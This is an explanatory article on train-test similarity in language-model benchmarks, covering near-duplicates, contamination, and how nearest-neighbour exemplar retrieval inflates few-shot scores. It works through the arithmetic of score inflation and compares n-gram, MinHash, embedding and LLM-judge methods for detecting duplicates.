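# Train-test similarity in language-model benchmarks, and how nearest-neighbour exemplar selection can inflate few-shot scores

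## What similarity between training and test items is, and how it enters a few-shot prompt

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to score language models. Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, is made up of real Google search queries. One of its test questions is "who plays max voice in a goofy movie". Its training questions, whose answers a system may learn from, include "who does max voice in a goofy movie", with the answer Jason Marsden. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) lists this pair among many others like it.

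A program that stores the training question and its answer needs no other information about films. It can compare the test question with every training question, find one that shares seven of its eight words, and return "Jason Marsden". Lewis and colleagues built programs that do this. Such a program is a copy baseline, which can only return answers that appear in the training set. Its answer still counts as correct, just as it would for a model that had recalled the cast list. People usually read a benchmark score as a measure of how well a system handles new questions, but this question nearly repeats one in the training set.

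Most benchmarks have a training set, which holds the items a system may use, and a test set, which holds the items evaluators keep back to score it. The split is the rule that assigns each item to one set or the other. Train-test similarity is how closely a test item resembles the training items, and researchers usually measure it against the closest one. A near-duplicate is a training item that differs from a test item by a few words and has the same answer, as in the pair about Max's voice.

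A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in different words. Lewis and colleagues give two trivia questions whose answer is Lindisfarne. One asks for the North Sea island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived. The other asks where Aidan founded a monastery in 653, and adds that a folk-rock band has the same name as the island. Such pairs are a minority in their data. Of 100 repeated questions they checked by hand, 81 differed from the training version by only a word or two. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which a training item is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. A more general problem with the same solution therefore counts too.

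Leakage is information about test answers that reaches the system in a way the score should not reward. Whether the pair about Max's voice counts as leakage therefore depends on what the score is meant to show. Looking up an old answer is fair if the score is only meant to show how often a trivia service with a large file of solved questions answers correctly, but not if it is meant to show what a language model has learned or can work out.

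### Why a random split leaves near-duplicates on both sides

Lewis and colleagues examined three question-answering datasets that have no exact duplicates and whose standard splits are random. They found that roughly three in ten test questions had a paraphrase in the training set. This happens because a random split assigns items one by one, so it divides groups of similar items between the training and test sets.

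A little arithmetic shows how reliably this happens. Suppose V items belong to one group, and a share ρ of the dataset goes to training. Take a member of the group that has landed in the test set. Each of the other V − 1 members misses the training set with probability 1 − ρ, so the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is

1 − (1 − ρ)^(V − 1).

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) give this formula for datasets that store several rows per source item. With five rows per source and an 80% training share, 99.84% of test rows have at least one row from the same source in the training set. A group of two is usually enough to produce such a match. In the version of Natural Questions that Lewis and colleagues used, 79,168 of 91,535 questions are training questions, so if a test question has a single near-duplicate elsewhere in the dataset, there is about an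 86% chance that the near-duplicate is in the training set.

Similar items accumulate in datasets partly because people ask popular questions repeatedly. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, kept only queries of eight words or more that several users had sent within a short period, which favours popular questions. They checked that each question was unique, but only by exact string match, so two questions that differ only in using "does" or "plays" would both pass. Lewis and colleagues found an average of 2.8 training duplicates for each repeated test question in this dataset.

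Templates also produce repeats across training and test sets. The bAbI tasks are short reasoning puzzles that a program generates by filling in sentence patterns. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that 23.2% of the test samples for one bAbI task also appear in the training set. For another task, 80.2% of test items matched a training item when only the question and the sentences needed to answer it were compared. StepGame, a similar generated dataset, had 1.09% overlap, all of it among the shortest puzzles, where few distinct combinations exist.

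Items may also share a source. In Natural Questions, 79% of the Wikipedia pages behind the development questions (a set separate from training and test, used while building a system) also occur in the training set. Two questions about one page may have different answers, but the overlap was large enough that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried a baseline that copies the answer passage of the closest training question.

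Sadab and Sakhawat measured how sharing source sentences between training and test data affects a classifier's score. Eight language models each summarised the same 4,206 Bangla sentences in emojis, and a classifier had to recover each sentence's emotion. Its macro-F1, which weights all emotions equally, was 0.630 when rows were split without regard to their source sentence and 0.598 when all eight rows from each sentence were kept on the same side of the split. The choice of split also changed which of the eight models ranked first. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, since varying the training share from 50% to 90% gave smaller gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points.

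### Through the weights or through the prompt

Items similar to a test item can influence a language model through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during a test. They can also influence it through its prompt, the text it receives as input.

Leakage through the training data is called contamination. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a school-level maths problem containing the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model is given only "Jerica is" and completes the rest exactly, the problem was very likely in its training data. Current models can reproduce much longer passages. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let models keep writing after they had finished an answer. In one run on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a model given problem 66 went on to write out problems 67 to 70 in order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base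 reproduced 9.1% of the HumanEval test set and Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%, counting only items where the complete question and reference answer matched.

In few-shot prompting, an evaluator places a small number of solved examples, called exemplars, before the test question, without changing the model's weights. The exemplars come from a set of labelled items called the exemplar pool, which is often the whole training set. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, write the resulting prompt as q₁ a₁ … qₖ aₖ q∗, where q₁ to qₖ are the exemplar questions, a₁ to aₖ are their answers, and q∗ is the test question.

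A few-shot prompt can contain the answer to a test question even if the model's developers removed every trace of Natural Questions from its training data. Suppose an evaluator puts the training question about Max's voice into the prompt, with its answer, Jason Marsden, and then asks the test question. The model can get the item right by repeating that name. Cleaning the training data could not have prevented this, because the evaluator added the answer later, when assembling the prompt. Conversely, a contaminated model can recite a test answer without any exemplars in the prompt.

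AI agents that search the web have a version of the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that looked things up while answering medical exam questions and sometimes found a page with the question and its answer. On the MedMCQA benchmark, one agent was right 97.5% of the time when it found such a page, and 84.4% of the time when its search results only pointed to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions. The comparison assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard, which may not be true, but the logs do show the agent in one case dropping its own reasoning and adopting the answer it had found.

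Evaluators can check prompts more easily than training data, because they can save the prompts and search them for near-duplicates of test items, while many developers keep their training data private.

### Nearest-neighbour selection, step by step

Early few-shot tests used the same exemplars for every question, either written by hand or drawn at random from the training data. Random selection seldom places a near-duplicate of the test question in the prompt, because a handful of draws from tens of thousands of items will almost always miss it. Nearest-neighbour selection instead picks the training items most similar to the test question. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made few-shot prompting popular. The procedure uses embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent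 texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together.

1. Embed the pool: run every training question xᵢ through a sentence encoder to get a vector vᵢ. The evaluator can do this once, in advance.
2. Embed the test question with the same encoder to get a vector v.
3. Score every pool item by its closeness to the test question. Liu and colleagues use either the negative Euclidean distance, −‖v − vᵢ‖, or the cosine similarity, (v · vᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖vᵢ‖), which depends only on the angle between the vectors.
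4. Rank the pool by this score and take the top k items together with their answers.
5. Build the prompt: write out the k questions and answers, add the test question, and send the whole text to the model.

The ranking in step 3 compares only questions and doesn't use the test answer, so the procedure breaks no rule about keeping test labels secret. But step 4 adds the chosen items' answers to the prompt, and a question that closely matches the test question will often have the same answer. Liu and colleagues chose 64 neighbours for each prompt from the 79,000 training questions of Natural Questions. A training question that differs from the test question by one verb would almost certainly be among those 64.

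Later systems keep the core of this method but vary the details. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained the encoder to favour exemplars that make the correct output more probable, and filled the prompt up to the model's length limit. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) still defines retrieval as taking the K highest-scoring items from the labelled dataset, though it warns that similarity may be a poor guide to how useful an exemplar is. The system in *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026) picks eight exemplars by counting shared tokens, the words or word pieces that a model reads. Its leakage controls restrict the exemplars to the training split and reserve the test labels for scoring. These rules are sensible, but they would still allow an exemplar that nearly duplicates a test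 item.

The term "5-shot" gives the number of exemplars the model reads, but not the number of labelled items used to select them. If an evaluator draws five exemplars at random from a pool of 79,000, the rest can be discarded without affecting the result. Nearest-neighbour selection searches all 79,000 items for each test question, and a smaller pool would provide worse matches.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that using many labelled examples to choose the wording of a prompt or the settings of a learning method "does not qualify as few-shot learning", and that such work should be compared with ordinary supervised methods that use the same total amount of data. They were writing about tuning, not the retrieval of exemplars for each test item, but it seems right to count the labelled examples available for retrieval in the same way.

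### Why practitioners use it

The method became popular because few-shot results depend heavily on the choice of exemplars. When Liu and colleagues used five random sets of exemplars to have GPT-3 judge whether film reviews are positive, its accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that ranks exemplar selection as the most important influence on few-shot results. Retrieval also takes little extra work, since it needs no change to the model and most benchmarks already come with a labelled training set. Most of the methods that Luo and colleagues survey take their exemplars from the same dataset as the test questions or from a closely related one.

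Similar exemplars can greatly improve a model's score without revealing the answer. Rubin and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a small open model, on BREAK, a benchmark where the system must rewrite a question as a numbered list of steps in a special notation. Random exemplars gave a score of 1.7, and exemplars chosen by word matching gave 26.0. One test item is about the code of the airport with the fewest flights, and their trained retriever found a training item about the code of the city with the most students. The model can follow that exemplar's layout of steps, but it still has to put in airports and flights and change "highest" to "lowest".

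*ThinkRetrieve* (2026) describes a system that retrieves similar solved math problems after a filter has removed suspected leaks. An audit found no case in which the first retrieved exemplar had the same final answer as the test problem. For a problem about expanding the seventh power of a sine, for example, the system retrieved one about the seventh power of a cosine. The two problems call for the same technique but ask for different quantities, so a model that copied the exemplar's answer would have been wrong.

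The closest exemplar is not always the best one. In *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025), a method that chooses one fixed set of exemplars for a whole task outperformed nearest-neighbour selection. The paper's explanation is that exemplars picked independently for each question can duplicate one another, so that several demonstrate the same skill.

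## How near-duplicates change a benchmark score: the arithmetic

Suppose that a share p of the test items have a near-duplicate in the exemplar pool. Write D for a system's accuracy on those items and R for its accuracy on the rest. The overall score is a weighted average:

score = p × D + (1 − p) × R.

An evaluator who compares nearest-neighbour selection with random selection uses the same test items and the same pool for both, so p stays the same. Subtracting one score from the other gives

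gain = p × (D_near − D_random) + (1 − p) × (R_near − R_random).

The gain on items with a near-duplicate is multiplied by p, and the gain on all other items is multiplied by 1 − p.

In an invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 30% are near-duplicated (p = 0.3). With random exemplar selection, the model gets 50% right among both the near-duplicated items and the others. With nearest-neighbour selection, it gets 90% of the near-duplicated items and 52% of the others right.

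| Test items | Number | Correct, random selection | Correct, nearest-neighbour selection | Extra correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a near-duplicate in the pool | 300 | 150 | 270 | 120 |
| Without one | 700 | 350 | 364 | 14 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 634 | 134 |

The score rises from 50% to 63.4%, and 12 of the 13.4 points come from the 300 near-duplicated items. On questions unlike anything in the pool, accuracy improves by only 2 points, which may be noise, since the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points if the two accuracies came from independent samples of 700. Someone who saw only the two totals would therefore overestimate how much the method improves the model on this kind of question.

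This example assumes that random selection does equally well on both groups. Real near-duplicates are often popular questions, which a model may answer correctly anyway. If random selection had scored 70% on them, nearest-neighbour selection would have added 20 points on that group, or 6 points to the total, with the same accuracies of 90% and 52%. The gap between the two groups under a single method therefore doesn't measure how much the near-duplicates helped. An evaluator has to run both methods on the same group to measure that.

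With training data, this is often the only method available, because nobody has a copy of the model trained without the suspect items. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, use the "estimated performance gain", which is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items that a search found clean. In the notation above, it equals p × (D − R). For the invented benchmark it is 11.4 points, whether the near-duplicates really added 12 points or 6. Singh and colleagues call this kind of evidence correlational and warn that a badly chosen detection rule may just pick out easy items.

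A large p has little effect on the score if D and R are nearly equal. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52% of Natural Questions was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score.

The gap between D and R also depends on what the model has to produce. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, derived a similar formula for collections of program code, with one term for the average over distinct files and another for the surplus copies. Allamanis then trained a small neural network to predict the next token in JavaScript files. Its accuracy was 55.1% when the test set included near-copies of training files and 49.1% without them. On identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions, accuracy fell from 17.7% to 8.6%. The drop was larger for identifiers, even though the duplicated files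 were the same, because a model can easily memorise names that it would struggle to guess.

Larger versions of the network gained more from the duplicates, and unequal gains can change how models rank. For example, 30% of a benchmark's items might be near-duplicated (p = 0.3). A model that scores 90% on those items and 52% on the rest would get 63.4% overall, while a model that scores 70% and 56% would get 60.2%, so the first would rank higher despite being worse on new items.

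### Why a larger pool raises the score

A copy baseline is a nearest-neighbour classifier, an old statistical method that gives a new point the label of the closest stored point. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out how often it errs as the number of stored points grows without limit. *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor classification*, by Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, restates the result for two labels, 0 and 1. Let η(x) be the probability that a point x has label 1.

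1. As the store grows, the closest stored point x′ moves arbitrarily near to x.
2. If η changes smoothly, η(x′) approaches η(x), so the two labels become like two draws from the same coin.
3. The copied label is wrong when the draws differ, which happens with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)).
4. Averaged over all points, this is at most 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate of the best possible rule.

If the best possible rule errs 5% of the time, copying has an error rate of at most 9.5% once the pool is large enough. If the question fully determines the answer, the best possible rule makes no errors, and with a big enough pool, neither would a program that only copies.

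Cover and Hart's theorem assumes that, at every point, either η is continuous or the point has a positive probability of recurring. Questions often fail the continuity condition, because changing "first" to "last" barely alters a question's wording but usually changes its answer. Popular questions meet the recurrence condition because people ask them again. The theorem applies to a classifier that can only copy a neighbour's label, and only prompt experiments can show whether a language model behaves like one when it is given a close exemplar.

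Chaudhuri and Dasgupta note that the k nearest of n stored points lie in a ball around the test question x that holds roughly k/n of the total probability. The 64 nearest exemplars in a pool of 1,000 therefore come from roughly the closest 6.4% of all questions, and a pool of 70,000 narrows this to 0.09%.

How much a larger pool shortens the distance to the nearest neighbour depends on the intrinsic dimension d, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. The number of stored points within a distance r of x grows like N × r^d, where N is the size of the pool. The nearest neighbour sits about where that number reaches one, so its distance shrinks like N^(−1/d), as *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics* (2026) sets out. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) uses the same relation to define d.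 A pool 70 times larger would bring the nearest neighbour 88% closer if d were 2, but only 35% closer if d were 10. For smoothly spread data with many dimensions, the distance therefore shrinks slowly as the pool grows.

Repeated questions behave differently, because a match is either in the pool or not. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, study the chance that a new draw is something that t earlier draws have not included. If question s comes up with probability p_s, the expected value of that chance is

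Σ p_s (1 − p_s)^t,

summed over all possible questions. It falls to zero as t grows. One minus this sum is the share of test items with a match in a pool of t items, so p rises with the size of the pool.

Suppose half of all queries come from 1,000 equally popular questions and the other half never repeat. As in the invented benchmark, accuracy under nearest-neighbour selection is 90% with a match and 52% without one, and accuracy under random selection is 50% for both groups.

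| Pool size | Test items with a match in the pool | Score, nearest-neighbour selection | Score, random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.4% | 52.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 19.7% | 59.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 49.7% | 70.9% | 50% |

Every row uses the same model and the same number of exemplars, and only the number of labelled questions available to choose from changes. Random selection gains nothing from a larger pool because it doesn't search the pool for similar questions. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern with GPT-3 on Natural Questions, where scores rose with pool size under nearest-neighbour selection but hardly changed under random selection.

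Near-duplicates are only one possible reason for scores to rise with more labelled examples. *Effective Demonstration Annotation for In-Context Learning via Language Model-Based Determinantal Point Process* (2024) increased the number of labelled examples from 16 to 800 and found that scores generally rose, which it attributes to a better chance of retrieving relevant examples. A relevant example may be a near-duplicate of the test question, or it may only show the model what a good answer looks like.

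How fast p grows depends on how concentrated the questions are. Berend and Kontorovich prove that no general rate exists, because with enough rare questions the unseen share can shrink arbitrarily slowly. But an evaluator can estimate p from the pool alone, using a method that Alan Turing developed. The share of pool questions that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next question will be new. If 7,000 of 10,000 pool questions have no match elsewhere in the pool, about 30% of new questions from the same source should have a match in it. The method assumes independent draws and a clear rule for when two questions count as the same.

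### Labelled examples that "few-shot" leaves out

In the invented example, going from 100 to 10,000 labelled questions adds 18 points, yet every row could be reported as a "5-shot" result. Perez and colleagues, who objected to uncounted labels used for tuning, distinguish three settings. In "true few-shot learning", the developer has only the few labelled examples provided and must make every decision with them. In "tuned few-shot learning", the developer also has a large labelled validation set for making choices such as the prompt's wording. In "multi-distribution" few-shot learning, the method also draws on labelled data from many other tasks. They argue that papers often compare results from different settings as if the settings were the same, and so credit the model with gains that came from the extra labels.

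One experiment measured how much extra labelled examples help in choosing a prompt. Language models were shown five examples of a relation, such as people and their birthplaces, and then completed new facts. Each relation had about twelve candidate prompts, and earlier work had used many held-out examples to find the best one. Choosing a prompt with only the five examples gave an accuracy 5 to 7 points below that of the best prompt, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation (testing each prompt on one example while showing the model the other four) picked the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for a random choice.

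Perez and colleagues got a similar result with ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a set of language tasks called SuperGLUE. ADAPET averaged 77.2 with the settings that scored best on the validation data, but 73.0 with settings chosen by cross-validation on 32 examples. The lower score was below the 74.1 of PET, an older method. Even "zero-shot" results can depend on labels. Perez and colleagues found from the published code of CLIP, an image classifier, that its developers had tuned its prompts on the 1.28 million labelled images of the ImageNet training set.

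Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, observe that retrieval methods often assume a fully labelled training set, and that earlier papers hardly discuss what the labels cost. They instead chose 100 or 18 items to label from a few thousand unlabelled ones, and used only those as exemplars. All 18 fitted in the prompt, so that setting needed no retrieval. Their selection method favours items that are varied and typical of the dataset. On six of ten tasks, 18 items chosen this way did better than 100 chosen at random. Most test items are unlikely to have a near-duplicate in so small a pool, so this is decent evidence that a good choice of exemplars can help without one.

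Other parts of the argument apply less well to retrieval. Perez and colleagues objected partly to undisclosed use of labels, but a paper on retrieval normally names its pool, and Liu and colleagues give the size of theirs. Labels can also provide more information about the test answers in retrieval. Picking one of twelve prompts can convey at most 3.6 bits (log₂ 12) about the held-out answers, and the same prompt has to serve every test item for the relation, whereas a retrieval pool can supply a separate answer for each item.

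Counting the labels doesn't correct for near-duplicates either. The comparison with supervised models that Perez and colleagues ask for is fairer, but the 79,000 questions used to train a supervised model include the near-duplicates too. Both scores may therefore overestimate performance on new questions.

### When a higher score is an inflated one

Whether 63.4% is too high depends on what someone wants to predict with it. Let q be the share of future queries that repeat something in the pool. Users will see an accuracy of q × D + (1 − q) × R, and the benchmark score minus that accuracy is (p − q) × (D − R). For the invented benchmark, with D at 90% and R at 52%, the score is right if q is 0.3. If no future queries repeat something in the pool, users will see 52%, and the score is 11.4 percentage points too high. If 80% of future queries do, users will see 82.4%, and the score is 19 points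 too low.

The argument for leaving a random split alone is that a service whose users repeat old questions should get credit for remembering the answers. Allamanis, whose paper argues against duplicates, accepts this for some tools and advises researchers to ask what data the tool will meet in use. A tool that suggests the next token as a programmer types should be tested without duplicates, because people paste copied code rather than retype it. JSNice restores meaningful variable names in scrambled JavaScript, and its developers told Allamanis that users often submit bundles containing well-known libraries, which the tool should recognise. JSNice got 55.0% of names right with duplicates in the test set and 34.4% without them. The lower figure is the better guide for entirely new code, but the higher one may be closer for bundles of familiar libraries.

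Translators have long worked this way on purpose. A translation memory stores approved translations, and when a new sentence resembles a stored one (a "fuzzy match"), the client usually wants the same terms and style again. In *Adaptive Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), Moslem, Haque and colleagues put fuzzy matches into the prompt of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. For English to Arabic, prompts with two fuzzy matches scored 38.4 on a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 28.9 for two random sentence pairs. Only 2.7% of the retrieved sentences were more than 90% similar to the new one, so most of the improvement probably came from looser resemblance. Even if all of it had come from near-copies, removing them would have made the test a worse measure of the work the client pays for.

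The opposing view is that near-duplicates are leakage even if real users would repeat questions just as often. Few readers of a result on Natural Questions plan to run a service with that exact pool behind it. Most take the score as a sign of how much the model knows or how well it reasons, and a repeated question is poor evidence of either.

Spiesberger and colleagues give this view some experimental support. They trained models further on semantic duplicates of a benchmark's items, and accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points on other items of the same benchmark, which the models had not seen in any form. Most of the gain did not carry over to other benchmarks that test similar skills, a pattern they call "shallow generalization". This complicates the arithmetic, because R, the accuracy on items without a duplicate, may itself be higher than the model's broader ability warrants.

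Taken to its limit, though, this view would rule out learning. Singh and colleagues point out that any model that beats random guessing must have got its ability from somewhere in its training data, and not all of that data is contamination. Teaching a method is also a legitimate use of an exemplar.

For most published scores, readers care about the model's ability, and 52% is the better measure of it. The defence of the random split holds when someone has a particular use in mind and has reason to think that q is close to p. A random split cannot establish this, because it only makes the test set resemble the rest of the dataset, which may not resemble the queries in actual use. In Natural Questions, the preference for popular queries should raise p relative to its value for all searches, while the removal of exact repeats lowers it.

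These calculations also assume that the evaluator can tell which items have a near-duplicate. Suppose the detection rule finds only 150 of the 300 such items in the invented benchmark. The other 150 stay in the supposedly clean group, where nearest-neighbour selection now gets 499 of 850 items right, or 58.7%. The gain over random selection on clean items would then appear to be 8.7 points, when the true figure is 2.

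## How similarity is measured, and what each measure misses

Whether a detection rule finds a near-duplicate depends on how it compares two texts. Some rules compare words or characters, some compare vectors that represent meaning, and some rely on a human or machine reader to decide whether two items pose the same problem. The test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and its training counterpart, "who does max voice in a goofy movie", are short enough to compare by hand.

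### Comparing words and characters

The strictest rule is exact match after normalisation, which checks whether two texts are identical once both are rewritten in a standard form. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (Zhao, Fountas and Wang, 2026) puts all text in lower case, deletes punctuation and collapses repeated spaces. After these steps, "Who does Max voice in A Goofy Movie?" matches the training question. The test question still doesn't, because it has "plays" where the training question has "does". Normalisation can also delete symbols that change the meaning, so that "What is 3 + 5?" and "What is 3 − 5?" both become "what is 3 5".

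N-gram rules allow partial matches. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a text of L words has L − n + 1 of them. If G(t) is the set of n-grams in a test item and G(s) the set in a training text, then

containment = |G(t) ∩ G(s)| / |G(t)|,

which is the share of the test item's n-grams that also occur in the training text. For the two questions, the result depends heavily on n.

| n | N-grams in each question | Shared | Containment |
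| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Many filters skip the calculation and flag any test item that shares one long n-gram with the training data. A 13-gram filter cannot match these two questions, since each has only 8 words. An 8-gram filter also misses the match, because each question is a single 8-gram and the two differ.

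Long texts can also go undetected. If every thirteenth word of a 100-word problem is replaced, only seven words change, but no unchanged run is longer than 12 words, so a 13-gram filter finds no match. A small n avoids this but produces many false matches, since thousands of unrelated questions contain "in a".

Jaccard similarity treats both texts alike. It divides the number of elements the two sets share by the number that occur in either:

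J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The two questions share 7 of their 9 distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. With bigrams (2-grams) instead of words, it is 5/9, or 0.56. Jaccard similarity works poorly when the texts differ greatly in length. If a web page with 1,000 distinct words quotes the whole test question, which has 8 distinct words, the containment is 1, but the Jaccard similarity is only 8/1,000.

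Computing it for every pair of texts in a large corpus would take too long, so engineers often estimate it with MinHash:

1. Choose a hash function, which assigns each word or n-gram a number that looks random.
2. Apply it to every element of a text and keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat this with k different hash functions, so that each text has a fingerprint of k numbers.
4. Compare two fingerprints position by position. The share of positions that agree is an estimate of J.

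The estimate works because each of the nine words in the combined set is equally likely to receive the smallest number. Both texts keep the same number if one of the seven shared words receives it, and different numbers if it goes to "plays" or "does", so the fingerprints agree at any position with probability 7/9. The standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k), or 0.037 for a fingerprint of 128 numbers. A filter that requires a similarity of 0.8 should reject this pair, but because of this error it would accept about one such pair in four.

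To save a great deal of computation, engineers also avoid comparing every fingerprint with every other. They cut each one into b bands of r numbers and compare two texts only if at least one band matches completely, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b. With 16 bands of 8 numbers, a pair with a similarity of 0.3 has about a 0.1% chance of being compared. The two questions about Max have a 90% chance, so the method misses one in ten pairs as similar as those.

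The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run that two texts share. A program finds it by filling in a grid:

L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if unit i of one text equals unit j of the other, and 0 otherwise.

The units can be words or characters, and the largest entry in the grid is the length of the longest shared run. For the two questions, that run is six words, "max voice in a goofy movie", or 28 characters, since the character count also includes the final "s" of "plays" and "does" and the space after it. The questions are only 36 and 35 characters long, so a rule that requires 50 shared characters can't match them.

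A related measure, the sequence ratio, adds up all the matching stretches. It is usually 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the texts. For this pair it is 64/71, or 0.90. The same pair scores 0.56, 0.78 or 0.90, depending on the formula.

### Comparing meaning

None of these rules would connect the two Lindisfarne questions, which ask for the same island in different words. TF-IDF takes a step towards this by giving informative words more weight. It multiplies a word's count in a text by log(N/d), where N is the number of texts in the collection and d is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 medical questions, a word that occurs in 500 gets a factor of 0.7, and a word that occurs in two gets 6.2. An evaluator then compares two texts by the cosine similarity of their weighted vectors. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) first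 compresses the vectors into fewer dimensions, so that words that tend to occur in the same texts count as related.

Embeddings from a neural encoder handle paraphrase better, but a high cosine similarity between two of them may reflect only a shared topic.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how often text pairs with high cosine similarity are semantic duplicates. They compared two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises) and CodeForces (competition problems), with training data from Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. They sampled pairs from the 0.1% with the highest cosine similarity and had a language model judge which were duplicates. Almost none were duplicates at the low end of this range, compared with 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8. Because even that group included pairs that were not duplicates, cosine similarity is better for finding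 possible duplicates than for confirming them.

A test item may have a duplicate in the training data that is not its closest match. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a semantic duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9% had one among the closest 100. Train-test similarity is usually measured against the single nearest item, so it can miss a duplicate that ranks tenth or fiftieth.

The evaluator must also decide which text to embed. To compare MBPP with general web text, Spiesberger and colleagues embedded the problems and their solutions separately. To compare it with instruction data, which pairs each request with a response, they joined each problem with its solution to match that format.

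A language-model judge reads both items and applies a written definition. Spiesberger and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which returned a yes or no, the type of relationship and an explanation. They instructed it to answer yes if the training item stated the same task as the test item, stated a broader task that includes it, or supplied the insight needed to solve it. They labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge.

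| Label given by hand | How the judge did |
| --- | --- |
| Exact or equivalent | Accepted at least 96% |
| Subset (CodeForces) | Missed 30.4% |
| Subset (MBPP) | Missed 16.5% |
| Not a duplicate | Wrongly accepted at most 5.5% |

When duplicates are rare, an error rate of 5.5% can make most of the judge's positive verdicts wrong. If 100 of 10,000 candidate pairs were real duplicates, the judge would accept about 96 of them and up to 545 of the other 9,900, so up to 85% of its positive verdicts would be wrong. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck every pair that the first judge accepted.

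They call their counts lower bounds, because the judge misses many real duplicates and their search covered only part of the data. But false positives raise the counts, especially the count of test items with at least one duplicate among 100 candidates. If the two judges together wrongly accepted just 1.4% of pairs, and the errors were independent, about 76% of test items would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. They report the same share for CodeForces, so that figure depends heavily on how well the second check works. The MBPP result is much less vulnerable to such errors, because about 40% of the candidates there counted as duplicates, far more than errors on this scale could produce.

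Human annotation is the standard against which researchers check the other measures. Two people label the same pairs, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from chance alone. Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 pairs and each labels 10 as duplicates. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so κ is only 0.44. Annotators can agree on nearly every pair and still disagree about half of the ones that matter.

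People also can't read millions of pairs, so they usually see only those that a faster rule has selected. They can reject its false positives but can't find the duplicates it missed. The 190 hand-labelled pairs show which duplicates the judge overlooked, but not how many the embedding search missed.

Database queries can also be compared by the results they return. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSQL*, trained a system on artificial tasks about the same 30 databases that its test tasks use. Their audit compares training and test tasks by wording, embeddings and query results. Two queries written completely differently may return the same table, which suggests that they answer the same question. But comparing results can also match unrelated queries that both return zero, and it can miss near-identical queries because changing one year can alter the whole result.

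### What published filters remove

Model developers mostly use rules based on words and characters to remove test items from training data, a step called decontamination. To test how well such rules catch semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the procedures from several model releases, along with some standard alternatives. They then counted how many of the pairs confirmed by their search and judges each procedure would have removed.

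| Rule | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50-character substring match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full Olmo 3 procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full Claude Opus 4.5 procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (Jaccard at least 0.8) with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings (similarity at least 0.8) | not run | 0.20% |
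| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single rule removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the rules left 89% of the CodeForces pairs and more than 99% of the MBPP pairs in place.

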